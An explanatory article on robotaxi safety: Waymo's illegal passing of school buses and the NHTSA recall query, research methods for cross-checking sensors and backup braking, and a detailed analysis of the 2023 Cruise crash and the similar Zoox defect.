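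By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The district had lent Waymo seven buses from different manufacturers and a car park for a four-hour test with two of the company's cars. School Transportation News quotes an official as saying that two or three more violations followed. A car park test may leave out passing traffic like that on East Oltorf Street. Atlanta's count had risen to nine, according to Education Week (2026).

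| Violations | What is known about the cause |
|---|---|
| Any in Atlanta before the August 2025 release | Unpublished |
| 12 citations, 25 September to 14 November 2025 | Software treated the car as blocking a priority vehicle, according to Waymo |
| Austin, 1 December 2025 | Unpublished |
| Austin, 12 January 2026 | Remote agent wrongly answered "No"; reason unknown |
| Austin, 14 January 2026 | Unpublished |
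| Austin, 25 March 2026 | Unpublished |

The Reuters report could be read as placing the exchange with the agent on 14 January, but NTSB describes it only for 12 January. NTSB later added the 25 March event to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). Other violations may also have involved remote agents. NHTSA (2025) suspected this before the January event. On 3 December, it asked Waymo what criteria the software or an agent used to decide that a car could pass a stopped bus.

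No published account of these events describes a Waymo hitting a child. Waymo reported no collisions linked to the recalled defect, and the NTSB reports none on 12 January. The child a Waymo hit in Santa Monica that month was apparently not near a school bus. Waymo argues that its cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus. That lowers the risk, but a child who steps out from in front of a bus may be hidden until the car is too close to stop.

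### The November 2026 recall query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the problem. NHTSA says most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the update on 17 November 2025, but it has not concluded that the update failed. In the query, which covers 2,895 vehicles, NHTSA will also look for the causes of the later incidents.

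Its "majority" does not match the school districts' published figures, which show 25 violations by 20 November 2025 and only about ten afterwards. NHTSA probably counted events that the districts had not published, perhaps from the records it had demanded from Waymo. The total is hard to check because NHTSA marked it confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing.

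Even if most of the violations did happen after the update, Waymos may now pass stopped school buses less often per mile than before. The defective software was in wide use for about two months, much less time than the period since the update. Waymo's weekly mileage also doubled, from about two million in October 2025 to over four million the following February. A fair comparison would divide violations by the number of stopped school buses the cars encountered, a figure NHTSA has requested from Waymo.

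The same figure would help show how Waymo compares with human drivers. Its safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) that the November updates had made the cars better than humans around school buses. Koopman estimates that the cars' record is perhaps ten times worse than that of humans, though he calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Neither published the data behind his claim.

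In response to the query, Waymo said it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Part of that period was the summer holiday, when few school buses run. The lack of citations is stronger evidence in Austin than in Atlanta, because Austin's buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing them, while Koopman notes that Atlanta's reports depend on someone happening to see the car.

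## Experiments in checking sensors against one another

When a self-driving car's camera and radar disagree about a pedestrian, the car has to decide what to do within a second or two, without time to wait or ask a remote agent. It can combine the two readings into one probability that a pedestrian is there, work out which sensor is wrong, or let a simpler backup system brake. Researchers tested versions of all three approaches between 2020 and 2023, mostly in simulators and with detectors that are now several years old.

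### Combining a camera and a radar

Suppose a robotaxi is approaching a spot where a person is in the lane one time in ten. The software estimates the probability that a person is there now as 0.02 from the camera's data alone and 0.8 from the radar's data alone. Both estimates already account for the prior probability of 0.1.

To combine them, the software converts each probability p to odds, p / (1 − p). It then divides each sensor's odds by the prior odds, which gives a ratio for how much that sensor's data should change the estimate:

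prior odds = 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.111

camera ratio = (0.02 / 0.98) / 0.111 = 0.184

radar ratio = (0.8 / 0.2) / 0.111 = 36

If the sensors err independently, the combined odds that a person is present are 0.111 × 0.184 × 36 = 0.735, a probability of 0.42. A car with a threshold of 0.5 would ignore the person, even though the sensor readings have made a person's presence four times as likely. The threshold is more at fault than the fusion, because a car that weighs a miss against a false alarm should brake at a much lower probability.

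A plain average of the two estimates gives 0.41, which matches the Bayesian result only by coincidence. If both estimates were 0.8, the average would also be 0.8, but the Bayesian calculation would give 0.993. Multiplying the camera's odds by the radar's without removing the prior gives a probability of only 0.08, because it counts the rarity of pedestrians twice.

The answer changes a great deal if the software accounts for a degraded sensor. The camera's ratio of 0.184 would be right if the camera missed 18% of people and detected no one in 98% of empty lanes. If glare makes it miss 80% of people, the ratio rises to 0.82, so its failure to detect anyone is hardly evidence that the lane is empty. If a nearby metal barrier produces ghost echoes, the radar's ratio might fall from 36 to 4.

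| Condition of the sensors | Camera ratio | Radar ratio | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both normal | 0.18 | 36 | 0.42 |
| Camera in glare | 0.82 | 36 | 0.77 |
| Radar beside a metal barrier | 0.18 | 4 | 0.08 |

The two sensors give the same estimates in every row. A car with several sensors therefore still needs a way to detect when one is degraded. Without it, Elon Musk's complaint that radar and cameras can conflict is partly justified.

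A single probability also hides the difference between good evidence that a lane is empty and no evidence at all. Geissler, Unnervik and Paulitsch (2020), in *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems*, kept the two apart in software for sensors mounted beside German roads. They used Dempster–Shafer theory, which divides belief among three options: the object exists, it does not exist, or its existence is unknown. In their scheme, a sensor gets less weight if it is generally unreliable, if the object is outside its field of view, or if something may be blocking the view. Call that weight T, and let E be how plausible the object is according to the sensor. The three beliefs are then

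exists = T·E, does not exist = T·(1 − E), unknown = 1 − T

For the camera in the example, where E = 0.02, a weight of 0.9 puts 0.88 of the belief on "does not exist" and 0.10 on "unknown". If glare cuts the weight to 0.2, those values become 0.20 and 0.80. The planner can then slow down because most of the belief is on "unknown", whereas E = 0.02 alone would never prompt it to.

Geissler and colleagues tested their checks on simulated versions of faults they had met in real roadside installations. Dirt, for example, can make a sensor miss more objects, and the air blast from a passing vehicle can knock it out of alignment. Each of the three faults they studied left a characteristic pattern in the plausibility figures. A roadside unit can collect these statistics for hours, but a car has to recognise a new fault before it reaches the pedestrian.

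### Working out which sensor is wrong

Antonante and colleagues compare the object lists from different parts of the perception system. If the camera's list and the lidar's list differ, at least one is wrong, but a single test can't show which. They therefore run many such tests and arrange them in a graph that links each possible failure to the tests that might reveal it. Software then searches for the smallest set of failures that would explain the results.

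A car can compare its camera with its lidar and with the fused list. If the camera disagrees with both, the simplest explanation is that the camera is wrong, because otherwise the lidar and the fused list would both have to be wrong.

A graph is κ-diagnosable if the software can always identify the failures correctly when there are no more than κ of them. For tests that compare two outputs, and that may pass when both are wrong in the same way, one condition is

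κ ≤ (N − 1) / 2

where N is the number of possible failures. Each failure also has to fall within at least κ tests, and the tests have to connect the failures closely enough. If each sensor can fail in only one way, two sensors give κ = 0, so the car can never be sure which of them is wrong. Three sensors, with a test for every pair, give κ = 1.

That guarantee does not cover two sensors failing together. Suppose fog hides a woman from both the camera and the lidar, and only the radar detects her. One false detection by the radar would explain the disagreement with fewer faults than two missed detections, so the software would wrongly identify the radar as the faulty sensor.

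Antonante and colleagues monitored Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, in a simulator. They compared the obstacle lists from the camera, lidar, radar and fusion software in six pairs. For each pair, one test compared the number of obstacles, another checked whether matched obstacles were within 2.5 metres of each other, and a third compared their labels. They ran these 18 tests every 0.3 seconds in ten scenarios, including one in which a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked truck.

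With perfect tests, this graph could identify up to five simultaneous failures. The number falls to three if a test may pass when everything it checks has failed, and to zero if a test may pass no matter which of the things it checks have failed. The paper describes tests of the last kind as the easiest to build, so in a real car there may be no guarantee of identifying even one failure.

The table compares two simple rules with the team's best method for identifying failures, a probabilistic version of the graph that learns how reliable each test is.

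| Method | Accuracy in identifying what failed | Accuracy in detecting that anything failed |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic graph | 93.3% | 76.7% |
| Blame the less reliable source in each failed test | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Blame both sources in each failed test | 84.8% | 89.1% |

(The paper's text gives 96.7% as the probabilistic graph's overall accuracy, but its table shows that this figure covers only the object lists, not the modules that produced them.)

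The probabilistic graph was less than one percentage point better at identifying failures than a fixed ranking of the sources, on a test set of only 165 samples. Accuracy also overstates how well all the methods work, because most possible failures are absent at any given moment. The probabilistic graph's reported recall was 67%, so it missed about a third of the failures.

It was worse than both simple rules at detecting that something had gone wrong, because it can explain a failed test as a false alarm. A moving car would therefore do better to treat any disagreement as a warning. Identifying the faulty part matters more to engineers deciding what to repair and to investigators trying to distinguish conflicting signals from a sensor failure after a crash.

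The team then tested the monitor on a scenario that was not in its training data, a deer crossing the road. The radar detected the deer but the camera did not, and the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.4 m/s (about 19 mph) and needed 1.4 seconds to stop. In ten more runs at different times of day and in different weather, the alarm came an average of 7.5 seconds before the collision, with no false alarms. The monitor did not control the car in these runs, so the claim that it could have prevented the collision rests on a calculation.

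The monitor's alarm also stopped partway through the approach. As the car drew closer, the deer left the radar's field of view, and the camera and lidar both missed it. The sensors' outputs all showed an empty road, so no test failed until the radar detected the deer again. A car programmed to release its brakes whenever the alarm stopped would have sped up toward an animal it had already detected. The paper suggests giving the monitor a memory, so that it could treat an obstacle that leaves a sensor's view as probably still there.

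Comparing lists over time also helps in other ways. When the researchers linked the tests from two successive moments, the best precision in detecting failures in the object lists rose from around 90% to 97%. They also describe a test that requires an object labelled a cyclist with a probability above 0.7 to keep that label, with a probability above 0.6, for the next five frames. A test like this would probably have flagged the changing labels in Tempe.

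### A simpler detector that can override the learned one

In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) add a second, simpler obstacle detector to the main driving software. If this detector finds an object that the main software has missed, and the car might not be able to stop before hitting it, the car brakes without first working out which sensor is wrong.

The simple detector uses lidar but no neural network. A lidar sends out beams at different vertical angles. On a flat road, a line between the points where two neighbouring beams land is nearly horizontal, but if the upper beam hits a person's legs, the line becomes steep. The algorithm works upward from the lowest beam and marks an obstacle where the slope changes by more than 10 degrees. It can't tell a pedestrian from a post, but the car has to avoid both.

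Because the method is plain geometry, engineers can calculate in advance how tall an object must be for the detector to find it at a given distance. Bansal and colleagues use this to derive a maximum speed at which the car can always stop for a stationary object that the main software has missed:

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

Here a is the deceleration, L is the computing delay and D is the distance available for stopping. For an object 0.75 metres tall, with a = 7.5 m/s² and L = 0.01 seconds, the calculated speed is 17.7 m/s, or about 40 mph. That speed implies that D is only about 21 metres, although the simulated lidar has a range of 100 metres. The lidar has just 32 beams, and the gaps between them widen with distance.

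Haze and fog reduce the limit further. According to the paper's rule of thumb, lidar range falls by a factor of ten in haze and a hundred in dense fog. A range of 100 metres would shrink to 10 metres in haze, where the formula would allow about 27 mph, and to 1 metre in dense fog, where it would allow about 8 mph. A car that followed these limits would be safe but would often hold up traffic.

The delay of 0.01 seconds is too optimistic. The paper's own timings show a worst case of nearly 0.05 seconds, though correcting this lowers the limit by less than 1 mph. A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the brakes reach full force at once. Uber allowed its brakes to build up force slowly, which would have made a large difference in Tempe.

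The researchers tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from a public Waymo dataset. The scenes contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision and were far enough from the car for the roof lidar to detect, counting the same object again in each new frame. An automatic comparison matched 7,402 of them. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and decided that the detector had found them all. They attributed 153 of the mismatches to labels that were misplaced or larger than the object, and 10 to the detector splitting one vehicle into pieces. The result is impressive, but it covers only clear weather, and the researchers judged the doubtful cases themselves.

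They then ran 2,400 simulations in which a car approached a stopped vehicle at 5 to 40 m/s from distances of 10 to 100 metres. In a third of these runs, they deleted the obstacle from the main software's list. Below the calculated speed limit, the outcomes in those runs were the same as when the car braked fully from the start. Some runs still ended in collisions because the car started too close to stop. Above the limit, the backup system had more collisions than immediate braking.

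The guarantee covers only stationary objects, not a pedestrian who walks into the lane. The backup can only brake, and it stops intervening as soon as the main software detects the obstacle, even if the car then hits it. Bansal and colleagues cite the Tempe crash as one motivation for their design. But Uber's software tracked Elaine Herzberg until the impact and failed to predict where she was going, so a check for missing objects might have found nothing to correct.

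The rate of false alarms is also uncertain. The paper compares normal driving with and without the backup in one scenario, which started at 1 m/s, and the backup caused a little extra braking. That test is too mild to show how the backup would perform on a city street. The corridor-based backup brake from 2026 had few false alarms in simulation but failed to brake for many avoidable collisions. Zoox has not published comparable figures for its collision checker.

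### What a second sensor buys

The collision model by Oboril and colleagues can be used to estimate how an improvement in detection changes the number of hours between crashes. They found from drone recordings of German motorways that a car spends about 20% of its time in situations where a missed detection would cause a collision, such as close behind a slower vehicle. They also estimated that human drivers there have one severe accident per 130,000 hours. To match that, an automated car could have at most one severe miss in about 26,000 hours.

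A single lidar detector fell far short of this. In 1.4 hours of recorded driving, it had three severe misses, lasting 17 frames in total. Oboril and colleagues counted each frame as a separate error, which gives 12 errors an hour and an estimated severe collision every 25 minutes. They made this estimate deliberately pessimistic by assuming that every vehicle ahead was standing still and the car was driving at the speed limit. Counting only three errors would lengthen the interval to a little over two hours. They also used an academic detector, and expect a commercial system with several sensors to do much better.

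How much extra sensors help depends on whether they fail independently. If a second sensor catches 99% of what the lidar misses, the interval between misses grows from 25 minutes to 42 hours. A third sensor of the same quality raises it to about 4,200 hours, still about a thirtieth of the human figure.

If two sensors each miss 1 person in 100 and their misses are independent, both miss the same person only 1 time in 10,000. The car gets this benefit only if it responds when either sensor detects someone, but then it also responds to the false alarms of both. If it waits for both to agree, it misses about 2 people in 100, more than it would with one sensor.

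Heavy rain can remove most of the gain even when the car responds to either sensor. Suppose that 2% of a car's encounters with pedestrians happen in heavy rain, and that each sensor then misses 40% of people. In better weather each misses only 0.2%, so the overall miss rate is still 1 in 100. The probability that both miss is

0.02 × 0.4² + 0.98 × 0.002² ≈ 0.0032

or about 1 in 310. Engineers call a shared source of failure like the rain a common cause.

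| How the misses are related | People missed by both sensors |
|---|---|
| Independent in all weather | 1 in 10,000 |
| More misses in rain, but independent within it | about 1 in 310 |
| In rain, both sensors miss the same people | about 1 in 125 |

These miss rates are invented for illustration. In the second row, the second sensor reduces misses by a factor of three, but a developer relying on the average miss rates would expect a factor of 100. Nearly all the remaining misses happen in rain, so a third sensor that also performs poorly in rain would add little. A sensor that works well in rain would help more, even if it were mediocre in other weather.

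The backup detector in Perception Simplex does not share the main software's neural network, so it should catch mistakes that come from the network's training. But both use the lidar, so fog that hides a person from one is likely to hide the person from the other.

### Ranking errors by the risk they create

Passengers would soon refuse to use a car that performed an emergency manoeuvre every time its sensors disagreed. In *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023) therefore estimate how much danger each error adds to the car's planned path. An undetected vehicle in the next street adds much less danger than one in the car's lane.

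Their method starts when a monitor detects an error, for instance when the radar registers an obstacle that the camera missed. The software then builds an alternative version of the scene that includes the obstacle. It may build several if the radar doesn't show whether the obstacle is a car or a pedestrian. For each version, a prediction network estimates how everyone might move, and the software scores the danger to the car, using, for example, the time left before a collision.

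Let A be the danger score in the scene as the car perceives it, B the score in the alternative scene, and θ the highest score the car will accept. The added risk is

R = Pr(B > θ | A ≤ θ)

This is the probability that the situation is too dangerous if the error is real, given that the danger is acceptable in the scene as the car perceives it. The software chooses θ so that most of the futures it predicts for the perceived scene fall below θ. A and B are not independent, because most of the scene is the same in both, so the method uses a copula, a statistical tool for modelling how two quantities vary together.

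A pedestrian's detection may flicker, so that she is on the car's list in one frame and gone in the next. If 100 predicted futures look acceptable without her, putting her back might make 2 of them dangerous when she is walking away on the far pavement (R = 0.02), but 60 when she is at the kerb just ahead (R = 0.6). The number of flickering frames would be the same in both cases, but only the second justifies braking.

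The researchers tested the method on 100 simulated perception failures. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was twice that of the best existing method they compared it with, and its warnings came early enough for the car to respond. One earlier approach assumed that other road users would try to collide with the car, so the car braked too readily.

The accuracy of the risk estimate depends on the accuracy of the predictions used to calculate it. With the predictions that Uber's software made in Tempe, the estimated risk would have been low until the last seconds. The method also assumes that at least one part of the perception system has detected the obstacle. If rain hides a pedestrian from every sensor, no disagreement starts the process, so the software never builds the scene that contains her.

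Newer designs may give a monitor less to compare. Waymo's system, for example, fuses its sensor data in one component, so a monitor may not get a separate object list from each sensor. The 2023 paper suggests that changes from one frame to the next could still reveal errors in such a system. This check would catch a pedestrian who was detected in some frames and missed in others, but not one the network never detected.

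## The Cruise crash in San Francisco, 2023

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, the driver of a Nissan hit a woman on a crosswalk by Market Street in San Francisco and threw her into the next lane. A driverless robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit her there and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries, and the Nissan's driver fled.

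The Cruise robotaxi had tracked the woman for 35 seconds before the Nissan hit her, but its software lost track of her in the last two seconds and braked for an object it had not identified. In Tempe, by contrast, Uber's software repeatedly discarded a pedestrian's tracking history but kept detecting her until the impact.

Most of the technical evidence comes from Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired. Cruise (2024) released Exponent's analysis as an appendix to a law firm's report, with many passages blacked out. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged the timelines in the two documents and criticised the car's design. A commentary from Stanford CIS (2024), a centre for internet law, notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Koopman advises readers to assume that both documents put Cruise in the best possible light.

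### From the green light to the final stop

The Nissan and the robotaxi had been waiting side by side at a red light, with the robotaxi nearer the kerb. After the light turned green, the woman started crossing the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The table gives times relative to the moment the robotaxi hit her.

| Seconds | Robotaxi's speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
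| −38.3 | | Robotaxi starts tracking her, correctly labelled as a pedestrian |
| −7.9 | 5.5 | She steps into the crosswalk, in the robotaxi's lane |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane |
| −4.7 | 15.0 | She stops in the Nissan's lane, facing oncoming traffic |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −2.0 | about 17.6 | Robotaxi drops her track; tracking is intermittent from here |
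| −1.17 | 17.9 | She comes off the Nissan |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.55 metres ahead |
| −0.3 | | Software labels her a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | Software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | 18.6 | Robotaxi hits her; software records a side impact |
| 0.23 | | Left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | First stop |
| 1.83 | | Robotaxi moves off to pull over, reaching 7.7 mph |
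| 5.8 | | Mismatched wheel speeds trigger a stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | Final stop |

The robotaxi more than doubled its speed while the woman was walking through its lane. Its software correctly predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time it arrived. Koopman still objects to the acceleration, because California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to reduce speed. Accelerating also left the car less time to react to anything unexpected.

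By 4.8 seconds before impact, the software's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. But according to Exponent, the software checked only whether either path would conflict with the robotaxi's own. It did not account for the possibility that the Nissan might hit her, so it had no basis for predicting that she would end up back in the robotaxi's lane.

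The car slowed by only half a mile per hour before it hit the pedestrian, and nearly all of the hard braking came afterwards. But Cruise told reporters that the car had "braked aggressively to minimize the impact", according to Axios' *Driverless cars may need to drive more like humans* (2023).

The car could have avoided the collision by responding earlier. The next table is based on a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², as in the earlier stopping calculations. The first two distances in the third column are estimates from the car's recorded speeds.

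| Event that prompts braking | Distance needed to stop | Distance to the point of impact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan hits her | 7.8 m | about 23 m | Stops well short |
| She comes off the Nissan | 8.0 m | about 9.7 m | Stops just short |
| She lands in the lane | 8.3 m | 6.55 m | Hits her at about 12 mph |

Exponent's estimate for the last case is more generous. Allowing only for the delay in the brakes themselves, it calculates that a braking command at 0.78 seconds would have avoided contact. It is therefore puzzling that Exponent also concludes the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the car had reacted to the Nissan hitting the woman, which happened more than two seconds before the last moment when braking would have worked.

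Exponent's argument about human drivers is more persuasive. It estimates that they need 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake, but only 2.9 seconds were available. However, companies promote robotaxis partly on their faster reactions, so slow human reactions are a weak defence. Koopman complains that the analysis judges the car sometimes as a highly capable robot and sometimes as an ordinary person, depending on which makes its behaviour look reasonable.

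### How tracking software keeps and deletes people

To link new detections to existing tracks, a tracker first predicts where each object should be now, usually by assuming steady motion:

predicted position = last position + velocity × time elapsed

The software then pairs detections with nearby predictions. Designers set a gate, the greatest distance at which the software may make a match, so that a detection on one pavement does not update the track of someone on the opposite pavement. For each match, the software moves the track to a point between the prediction and the detection. A Kalman filter, the usual method, calculates how much weight to give each.

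When a detection doesn't match any existing track, the software starts a new one. A track that has no matching detection "coasts", meaning that the software keeps moving it along its predicted path. The software deletes the track after a certain number of missed detections.

Suppose a woman is walking toward a traffic lane at 1.5 m/s. The car scans ten times a second, so she moves 15 centimetres between scans. A parked van hides her from the car for six scans. The table compares a tracker that deletes a track after 3 missed scans with one that deletes it after 30. Distances are from the woman to the edge of the lane.

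| Scan | Detection | Deletes after 3 misses | Deletes after 30 misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 4.00, 3.85, 3.70 m | Track moving at 1.5 m/s | Track moving at 1.5 m/s |
| 4 and 5 | None | Predicts 3.55, 3.40 m | Predicts 3.55, 3.40 m |
| 6 | None | Deletes track | Predicts 3.25 m |
| 7 to 9 | None | No person on the list | Predicts 3.10, 2.95, 2.80 m |
| 10 | 2.65 m | New track, speed unknown | Matches prediction; still 1.5 m/s |

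The tracker with the shorter memory dropped the woman for four scans, then had to measure her speed again when she was already closer to the lane. If she had climbed into the van at scan 4, however, the tracker with the longer memory would have kept moving her estimated position forward. After 2.5 seconds it would have placed her in the lane, and the car would have braked for someone who was not there. The tracker with the shorter memory would have removed her after 0.3 seconds.

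Widening the gate helps when a person changes speed while hidden, because she may reappear some distance from her predicted position. But it also makes the tracker more likely to attach her track to a different pedestrian who walks out from behind the van.

A fixed number of misses is a crude rule, because a miss means little if the sensors could not have detected the person anyway. Let p be the probability that the detector finds her in one scan if she is still there. If the misses are independent, the odds that she is there after k misses are

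odds after k misses = starting odds × (1 − p)^k

Suppose the software starts with a 95% probability that she is there, which is odds of 19 to 1. If she is in the open, where the probability of detecting her is p = 0.9, three misses cut the odds to 0.019 to 1, a probability of about 2%. If she is behind the van, where p might be 0.05, the same misses leave the probability at 94%. The software can safely delete the first track, but it should keep the second. *Occlusion-Aware Multi-Object Tracking via Expected Probability of Detection* (2025) bases its tracking method on this expected probability of detection.

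The same reasoning applies to the space around a car's own bumper, where the bodywork blocks the sensors' view.

### Why Cruise's car lost her

The woman's movement changed abruptly when the Nissan hit her. Just before the impact, Cruise's software had estimated her speed at 2.6 mph, or about 12 centimetres per scan at ten scans a second. Someone moving at the Nissan's speed would cover 97 centimetres per scan. After five missed scans, she could be almost 5 metres from where the software had last detected her, while its prediction would have moved only about 60 centimetres. If the detector then found her again, the detection might fall outside the gate and start a new track with no history.

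This is an inference, because the published analysis does not give Cruise's gate or deletion rule. Exponent reports that classification and tracking became intermittent within a second of the Nissan's impact. After the last correct label, the software detected occupied space in front of the car and braked for it, but did not link it to the pedestrian it had been following.

### Memory in learned networks

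A tracker can store an object's appearance as well as its position. *Detector-Integrated Multi-Cue Association for Occlusion-Aware UAV Multi-Object Tracking* (2026) adds this ability to a tracker for drone video. The network that detects each vehicle also produces a numerical description of its appearance, which the tracker stores and compares with later detections. The tracker can then identify a vehicle that reappears away from its predicted position.

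In two videos where a bridge hid vehicles for several frames, trackers that relied only on motion often gave the returning vehicles new identities. The tracker with the appearance memory kept the same identity for every vehicle observed. Across the test data, it made 55.0% fewer identity switches than BoT-SORT and 58.7% fewer than DeepSORT, two established trackers.

The new tracker's memory still had limits. In other examples, it kept the identities of four out of five vehicles after a tree, a van, a traffic-light board or a toll-station roof had hidden them. It labelled the fifth as a new vehicle after 50 hidden frames, or about 1.7 seconds at 30 frames a second, a common video rate. The new tracker had the best IDF1, a score out of 100 for keeping identities consistent, of the six trackers compared, but it scored only 37.87.

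A tracker that remembered the woman's appearance might have helped somewhat in San Francisco, because her clothes did not change when the Nissan hit her. But her shape changed as she went from standing upright to tumbling over a roof to lying face down, while a vehicle seen from a drone keeps roughly the same shape, so results for vehicles may overstate how well such a tracker would have recognised her.

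Other networks have no separate list of tracks. Some take in a fixed window of recent frames. A network with a two-second window can still use an image of a person who disappeared 1.9 seconds ago, but it loses all information about her once her last image leaves the window. Others keep a summary of past frames, stored as a long set of numbers that each new frame partly overwrites. If a summary kept 90% of its old content in each frame, at ten frames a second about 35% would remain after one second and 12% after two. Real networks learn how much to keep, and the amount can vary with the scene.

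The training data therefore helps determine what such a network retains. If the people who label the data mark only visible pedestrians, the network learns to remove a person as soon as a van hides her, but if they continue to mark her while she is hidden, it learns to keep her. Few training sets are likely to contain a pedestrian tumbling from one car into the path of another, so good performance with parked vans is little evidence that a network will handle this case. An engineer also cannot fix the network by raising a deletion limit from 3 missed detections to 30. Engineers usually retrain it instead, then check that it has not started to keep tracking people who have left.

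Cruise's car used a learned network for prediction. Exponent says this network interpreted the motion of tracked objects together with information about the scene. The network could not easily have recovered a pedestrian who was missing from the list of tracked objects.

### Why the car moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software could hold the car still or move it out of traffic. A collision detection system chose between the two based on the type of object, the location of the impact and the likely severity. It treated anything other than a motor vehicle or another large object as a vulnerable road user, meaning a person outside a vehicle. Exponent therefore concludes that the software's unstable classification of the pedestrian did not affect the car's response to the collision.

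The system located the impact using its tracks from the moment before. By then the woman was mostly blocked from the lidars' view, and they could detect only her raised leg, which was bent up and out toward the next lane. The track placed her at the side of the car, although the front bumper had hit her. The system therefore recorded a side impact and ordered an "outermost lane stop" instead of an emergency stop.

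The car was already in the outermost lane and, with a correct map, would have met the location requirement for that manoeuvre without moving. But the map, which was the car's longest-lasting memory of the street, mislabelled the lane's outer edge, so the software determined that the car still had to move over.

The car would probably have stayed stopped if it had either located the impact correctly or had a correct map. Exponent names the false side impact as the root cause and the map as a contributing factor, and Cruise agrees. That ranking makes sense because correcting the map would not have protected someone hit in an inner lane, where a car that wrongly detected a side impact would still have pulled over. Koopman argues that mapping errors are inevitable and that the car has to remain safe despite them.

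The car had further evidence of the woman while it was dragging her. Its wide-angle left camera recorded her feet and lower legs until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. At 3.8 seconds, her body's resistance set off the traction control. Two seconds later, one wheel had turned so differently from the others that the car entered a degraded state and began to stop.

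So a safeguard against problems with the car's own operation stopped it, although its system had not recognised that a person was underneath. Koopman reports that without the safeguard, the pullover might have continued for up to 100 feet.

### Whether a car should forget a person hit beside it

Koopman argues that a car should not "forget" a pedestrian whom another vehicle has just hit a few feet away. The Cruise car had tracked her to the point of impact, lost her, and soon afterwards hit something it could not identify. Losing track of her did not mean that she had left. In his view, the car should therefore have needed at least a remote assistant's approval before it moved. He also recommends that, after a collision, a car locate every vulnerable road user, including any who may be underneath it, before it moves.

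Cruise employees called the idea of tracking a person through such an impact "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Exact tracking is indeed hard, because a tumbling body is difficult to follow or predict. But to stay still, the car needed only to keep a record that a pedestrian had been close by and had not been seen to leave.

A robotaxi passes thousands of people in ordinary driving, so if it kept tracks too long, it would often brake for people who were no longer there. Keeping tracks longer after a collision would cause far fewer problems, because collisions are rare and the car has already stopped. Designers could therefore let tracks expire quickly in normal traffic but stop deleting them after an impact, or after a collision in the next lane, until a sensor or a person confirms that the space is clear.

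The best argument for pulling over is that a stationary robotaxi can block traffic or an ambulance. San Francisco had criticised Cruise for stranded cars before the crash, and Koopman suspects this pressure may have influenced the design. In this case, a short wait would have given a human time to look. Remote assistants connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. One later recalled that you could "see and hear the bumps".

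Before the impact, the same long memory would have helped only if the planner had used it. The car still had the woman's track and a camera image of the Nissan hitting her 2.9 seconds before it hit her itself, yet it did not slow down. Koopman told Axios that a reasonable driver who sees something very bad happen on the road slows down as a precaution. Because the car still had her position, this part of the failure was in prediction and planning.

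Exponent found no failure in the vehicle, sensors, actuators, computers or software that could have contributed to the crash. Early that morning, the car had signaled that its right front camera needed recalibration, but technicians cleaned the sensors and completed the calibration tests before noon. The car was not in a degraded state just before the crash. Exponent did not have time to evaluate every part of the driving software, so its findings do not rule out a software fault.

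The crash is best classed as a memory conflict, made worse by low-confidence sensing close to the bumper. Koopman treats it as evidence that developers must look for functional insufficiencies as well as broken parts. The map's wrong label is harder to classify because it was an error in the data, even if every program that read it worked as intended.

### Cruise's recall and a similar defect at Zoox

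Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the defect as the car pulling over after a collision when it should have stayed where it was. Cruise said this could happen after a car hit a pedestrian lying low in its path. The recall covered all 950 copies of its driverless software. By then California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the company had not been clear with regulators about the dragging.

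Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles. At a rate of one per 10 million miles, the chance of at least one such crash over five million miles would have been about 39%, compared with 5% at one per 100 million. One crash is not enough to determine the rate, but it fits the higher rate better.

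Cruise says that with its updated collision detection software, the car would have remained stationary after hitting the woman. That would have prevented the dragging but not the car's initial impact with her. Cruise does not claim that the update would have made the car keep tracking her or brake when the Nissan hit her.

A robotaxi from another company, Zoox, showed a related weakness in San Francisco on 8 May 2025. A person on an e-scooter hit the stopped, empty car and fell beside it. The car then started to move, though it did not touch the rider. Zoox explains in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) that a car stopped or moving at less than 0.5 m/s might drive off without continuing to detect someone lying right next to it. Zoox paused its driverless operations, updated the software by 21 May and recalled 270 vehicles.

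Zoox says the risk does not arise at higher speeds, partly because a separate system detects impacts and alerts its remote staff. This design is closer than Cruise's to what Koopman recommends, since a human can check the scene even if the tracker has lost the person. But Zoox does not say whether that system detected the scooter's impact, or why the car could start moving afterwards.

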